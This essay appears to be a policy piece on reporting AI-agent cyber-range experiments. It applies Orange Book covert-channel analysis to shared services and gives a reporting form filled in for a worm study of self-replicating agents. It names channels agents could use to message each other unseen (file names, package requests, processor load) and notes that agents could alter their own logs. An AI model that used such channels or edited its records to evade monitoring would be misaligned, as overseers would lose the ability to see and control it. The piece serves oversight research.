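A laboratory report lists the substances tested, so customers know that a test for lead doesn't check for arsenic. Range reports should list the channels tested for the same reason. But unlike chemicals, agents can invent a new channel to avoid the test.

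### How much could an unwatched channel carry?

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, graded computer systems by how well they protected classified information. To earn one of the top three grades, developers had to search for covert channels, which are ways for programs on the same computer to pass information to each other in violation of its security rules. They then had to measure or estimate the maximum rate at which each channel could carry information.

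In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a way to search for hidden channels between programs. An analyst lists every feature of every shared resource and notes which programs can change it and which can observe it. A feature that one program can change and another can observe is a possible channel. A team could draw up the same list for a cyber range before releasing any agents.

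| Feature of a shared service | Can one agent change it? | Can another agent observe it? | Possible channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in a package store that accepts uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The store's record of requested addresses | Yes, by requesting one | Yes, if the store shows it | Yes |
| Waiting time for a shared pool of processors | Yes, by sending many requests | Yes, roughly | Yes |
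| A read-only software manual | No | Yes | No |

The record of requested addresses in OpenAI's package store is a real example. A list like this would have identified it in advance, without anyone having to guess what agents might write there.

The Orange Book's guidance classed channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-speed, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It described rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to log the use of any channel that could exceed one bit every ten seconds.

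These limits would be too generous for a worm, which can do a lot with a short message. A 12-character password takes 96 bits in the usual encoding. At one bit every ten seconds, an agent could send one in 16 minutes, or 630 in a seven-day experiment. Copying the 119 GB model from Palisade's tests would take about 30,000 years even at one bit per second. A useful report would therefore compare each channel's capacity with what the agents might send through it.

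Developers also had to document the capacity of any known storage channel (one that works by changing something another program can read) if the system's logs couldn't detect its use. Range researchers could adopt this requirement almost unchanged, listing each known channel whose use their logs can't detect, along with its capacity. The list would omit channels that nobody thought of, and a high capacity wouldn't show that agents had used a channel, so researchers would still need to report a measured sensitivity.

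### A form for range results

The form below has eight entries and would fit on one page. The right-hand column fills it in for the Toronto worm study, as far as the published results allow.

| What to report | Entry for the worm study |
|---|---|
| Question answered | How many of 33 vulnerable, undefended hosts will cooperating replicas reach in seven days, if every host can reach every other? |
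| Count and interval | 20.4 hosts on average over 15 runs. The 95% interval for the average is 18.6 to 22.2, if the published ± 3.2 is a standard deviation. |
| Channels watched for unplanned messages | None reported |
| Channels known but not watched | Not reported. Candidates include file names, package requests and the load on the processors. |
| Measured sensitivity of the search | Not reported |
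| Coverage of the records | Not reported. Agents could alter their own logs. |
| Shared services provided | Package store, password store, target reservations, pool of 30 GPUs |
| Likely direction of error | See the next table |

Entering "not reported" keeps readers from assuming zero and shows the team what to measure next time. The coverage entry could come from a check like the one METR made at OpenAI, where it traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the action that produced them.

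The count needs a clear denominator. Guan and colleagues give an overall success rate of 44% for break-in attempts, but 52% for published software flaws and 55% for bad practices such as default passwords. An overall rate can't normally be lower than the rates for both its parts. It is probably lower here because, according to a footnote, the rates for the two kinds of weakness are averages over hosts, so an easy host that fell on the first attempt counts as much as a difficult one that took dozens. Either average is reasonable, but a form should state which one it uses.

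A single direction of error for the whole study would be misleading, so each conclusion needs its own.

| Conclusion someone might draw | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The worm reached about 20 hosts per run in this test | Slightly too low, if any replicas were missing from the logs |
| One agent working alone would reach 20 hosts | Too high |
| A typical company would lose 62% of its hosts | Probably too high, because more hosts would be secure and somebody would be defending them |
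| Removing the password store would stop the replicas from sharing passwords | Too optimistic, if they can use another channel |
| Next year's models will do no better | Almost certainly too optimistic |

Most officials will read only a summary. A poor one, invented here but close to the coverage, would be:

> An AI worm took over 74% of a company's network, and the true figure is even higher because researchers can't see everything the agents say to each other.

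A better version is:

> Cooperating copies of an AI agent spread to about 20 of the 33 machines on a test network in a week. The machines were deliberately vulnerable and undefended, so a well-defended company would probably lose fewer. The researchers don't report checking for unplanned cooperation.

The better sentence is longer and less likely to make headlines. It reports a count of machines that ran a working copy instead of the 74%. It also leaves out the claim that unseen messages make the true figure higher, because the count already includes their effect.

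### Who should know which channels were unwatched?

Publishing a list of unwatched channels could help someone build a worm, and it could also help the agents. Agents at OpenAI had already made plans based on a paper about their own benchmark, and a later model might use such a list in the same way or learn it in training.

The danger of publishing a list of channels that monitoring misses depends on how specific the list is and whether the system is still running. People already know that agents can hide messages in file names or in the timing of requests, so naming these categories adds little risk. Naming the exact service that a company's monitoring currently ignores is much more dangerous. Researchers can usually publish the whole list if the experiment is finished and the range no longer exists. If the system is still live, the company should close the gap before the list is published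 or give the details only to people who need them.

Companies can also use secrecy to hide gaps that are merely embarrassing. SB 53 limits this a little: developers may remove details from their published reports to protect cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Officials can receive more than the public. In California and New York, large developers send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, according to the text of SB 53 and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A developer could attach its list of unwatched channels, though neither law requires this. Under the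 EU code, the AI Office gets the full report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it, and the public gets a summary.

Independent assessors can help readers who aren't allowed to see the details. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but kept the right to remove non-public information from what the two groups published. METR's report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR took no payment for the work, which makes this statement easier to believe. An assessor could also read the full list of unwatched channels and publish a statement on whether any of them could change the result, though statements of either kind cover only what the company showed the assessor.

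The Toronto team has chosen a similar compromise for its worm. It has withheld the worm's code and some of its design, told several Canadian government bodies about the threat, and is working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access. But it plans to release the imitation company network publicly. Other researchers could then use the network to measure how many planted messages their monitoring catches, without handling the worm.
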